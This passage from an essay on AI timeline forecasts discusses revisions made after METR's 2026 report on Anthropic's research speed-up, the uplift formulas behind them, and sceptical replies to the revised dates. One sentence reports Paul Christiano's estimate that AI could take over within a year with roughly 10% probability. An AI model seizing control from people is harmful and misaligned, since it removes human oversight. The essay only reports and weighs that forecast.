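The headline was wrong, since Epoch AI's own index kept rising at its steady rate until June 2026 and rose faster in the autumn. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) found that the time horizons of new models were still following the fast trend that began in 2024. Epoch AI's original claim is harder to judge because companies don't publish figures for reasoning computation. Growth in that computation may well have slowed as expected while other improvements made up for it. Readers could have judged the forecast either way if it had given a probability of a slowdown.

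### The revision of November 2026

The AI Futures Project has published its changing forecasts in unusual detail. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* put full automation of coding three to five years later than the models behind *AI 2027* had. One important reason was a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the work itself.

Forecast dates moved earlier again during 2026. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an AI that could replace all of a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that by August his median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030.

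METR's assessment of Anthropic appeared on 5 November, and five days later Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts. From METR's figures, they inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. They now all thought that a superhuman AI researcher, good enough for a company to prefer it to its entire human research staff, would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

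Several methods produced these dates. "Research taste" in the table means skill at choosing which experiments to run.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the growth of labour uplift reported by Anthropic's staff | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
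| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |

Davidson argues that AI seems both closer to automating research and to be approaching it faster, which supports a large revision. Together, these changes greatly shorten the expected time to automation. The forecast based on research taste only requires the recent pace to continue, not further acceleration or METR's uncertain judgement that AI caused most of the speed-up. The surprise also concerned the same quantity that the group had lowered a year earlier, which is a good reason to doubt the old model.

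How far one report should move a forecast depends on how much someone trusted the model before. Suppose METR was ten times as likely to publish such findings if the true speed-up was at least 1.7 as if it was smaller. Someone who fully trusted the model should then raise their probability of a speed-up that large from 4% to 29%. Someone who gave the model only a 50% chance of being right, and thought the chance of such a speed-up was 30% if the model was wrong, should go from 17% to 67%. If METR was only three times as likely to publish the findings, the second person should go from 17% to 38%.

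Anthropic's redactions weaken the evidence for everyone except METR and Anthropic. METR estimates that the pace increased in total by a factor of 1.3 to 3. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it contributed a factor of from about 1.2 to more than 2. A factor of 1.2 would hardly have required a revision.

The methods in the table are also less independent than they look, because they draw heavily on METR's report and on information from Anthropic. An error in either source would shift several dates together. The earliest date comes from keeping only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up. If some of the real speed-up came from reinforcement learning or extra chips for experiments, this procedure wrongly attributes that part to AI labour and then projects that labour forward. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up in May, the date moved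 later.

The simple formula the group had published in August shows how much depends on the starting figure. It assumes that the uplift AI gives to coding, minus one, doubles at a steady rate:

time to full automation of coding = doubling time × log₂((final uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

In August, Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a final uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which puts the final uplift 21 months away. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 12 in October. If that figure applied to coding, only four months would be left. What OpenAI's researchers would give up to keep their agents implies a present uplift of 1.7, which would make the wait 24 months.

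A substantial move towards earlier dates was justified, but the evidence is too weak to support such agreement on a single year. In August the three forecasters' medians for automated coding were more than two years apart, and they have not since found three independent reasons to agree. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. He also thinks that many were correcting forecasts they should have changed months earlier. That would explain why people moved so far after one report, so the size of the shift doesn't show that the report is strong evidence.

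### Christiano's forecast and the sceptics

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a personal forecast in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. He thought the risk of AI taking over within the year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and considerably higher if developers pressed ahead without precautions.

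This forecast has a date and a probability, but superintelligence arriving by that date would be much stronger evidence for Christiano's model than its not arriving would be against it. If a sceptic gives superintelligence by November 2027 a 2% chance, and an observer finds the sceptic and Christiano equally credible, its arrival by then should make the observer 94% confident that Christiano had the better model. If it doesn't arrive, the observer's confidence in him should fall only from 50% to 40%, because he also thought it would probably not arrive. If companies do slow down, the forecast will remain untested.

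Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that the findings concern the automation of AI research and provide little evidence about what comes after it. An AI that surpasses people at AI research might still lack the data to surpass them in law or medicine, where answers are harder to check. Anyone who already expected progress to stall at that stage has no reason to change their mind because of METR's report.

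He also finds the uplift figures implausible. In his earlier analysis, he had used a sevenfold increase in the speed of each researcher to explain most of the acceleration. Under Greenblatt's formula, in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and computing power 0.45, that is worth as much as

7^(0.55 ÷ 0.45) = 10.8 times the computing power

Anthropic should then be willing to lose 91% of its computing power for experiments or, by a similar calculation, 98% of its researchers, rather than its best AI. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's staff would agree to either trade. From the survey of OpenAI's researchers, he calculates a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. This is a useful check on the reports from Anthropic, although the two companies may not benefit equally from AI.

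Tadepalli's other evidence is that Google DeepMind caught up with its rivals in the autumn, even though AI appeared to be speeding up its research much less than Anthropic's. If AI labour were now decisive, the company with the most of it should be pulling ahead. But catching up is easier than leading, so this is stronger evidence against a runaway lead than against AI-driven progress at the frontier.

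He also suspects that people change their forecasts more readily in response to evidence of fast progress than to evidence against it. Forecasts should not move in a predictable direction, because a forecaster who expects next month's news to bring the date forward should bring it forward now. The AI Futures Project did once move its dates later, in December 2025, but this turned out to be the wrong direction.

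### Trends and expert judgement

Simple extrapolation has a better record than most individual experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules on the 38 questions with known answers. One rule assumed that nothing would change, and the other assumed that the current trend would continue. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it beat extending the trend. This is partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, so the result does not show that trends are equally reliable for AI.

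For AI, the rule works only if the forecaster picks the right trend and scale. In January 2026, one trend in METR's data implied a time horizon of under 20 hours by the end of the year, and another implied about 49 hours. Choosing between them required judgement, and the people who had followed the recent models were best placed to do it. No extrapolation from before 2024 would have predicted that progress would speed up that year.

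Extrapolation is also less useful for questions further from measured ability. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, observes that successful AI forecasters got there by trusting straight lines on logarithmic charts, even when the results sounded like science fiction. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the years to 2026 held up well on technical matters but much less well on politics and culture, which had no such lines to extend.

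Even with a perfect trend, a forecaster has to decide what level of ability counts as full automation. In April, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed to automate coding from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. With steady doubling from a one-hour horizon, automation would be 69 months away under the old estimates and 44 under the new ones. His own model assumes that doublings get faster, so its dates are earlier. About six of the 25 months' difference come from the lower requirement, which trend data could not have determined.
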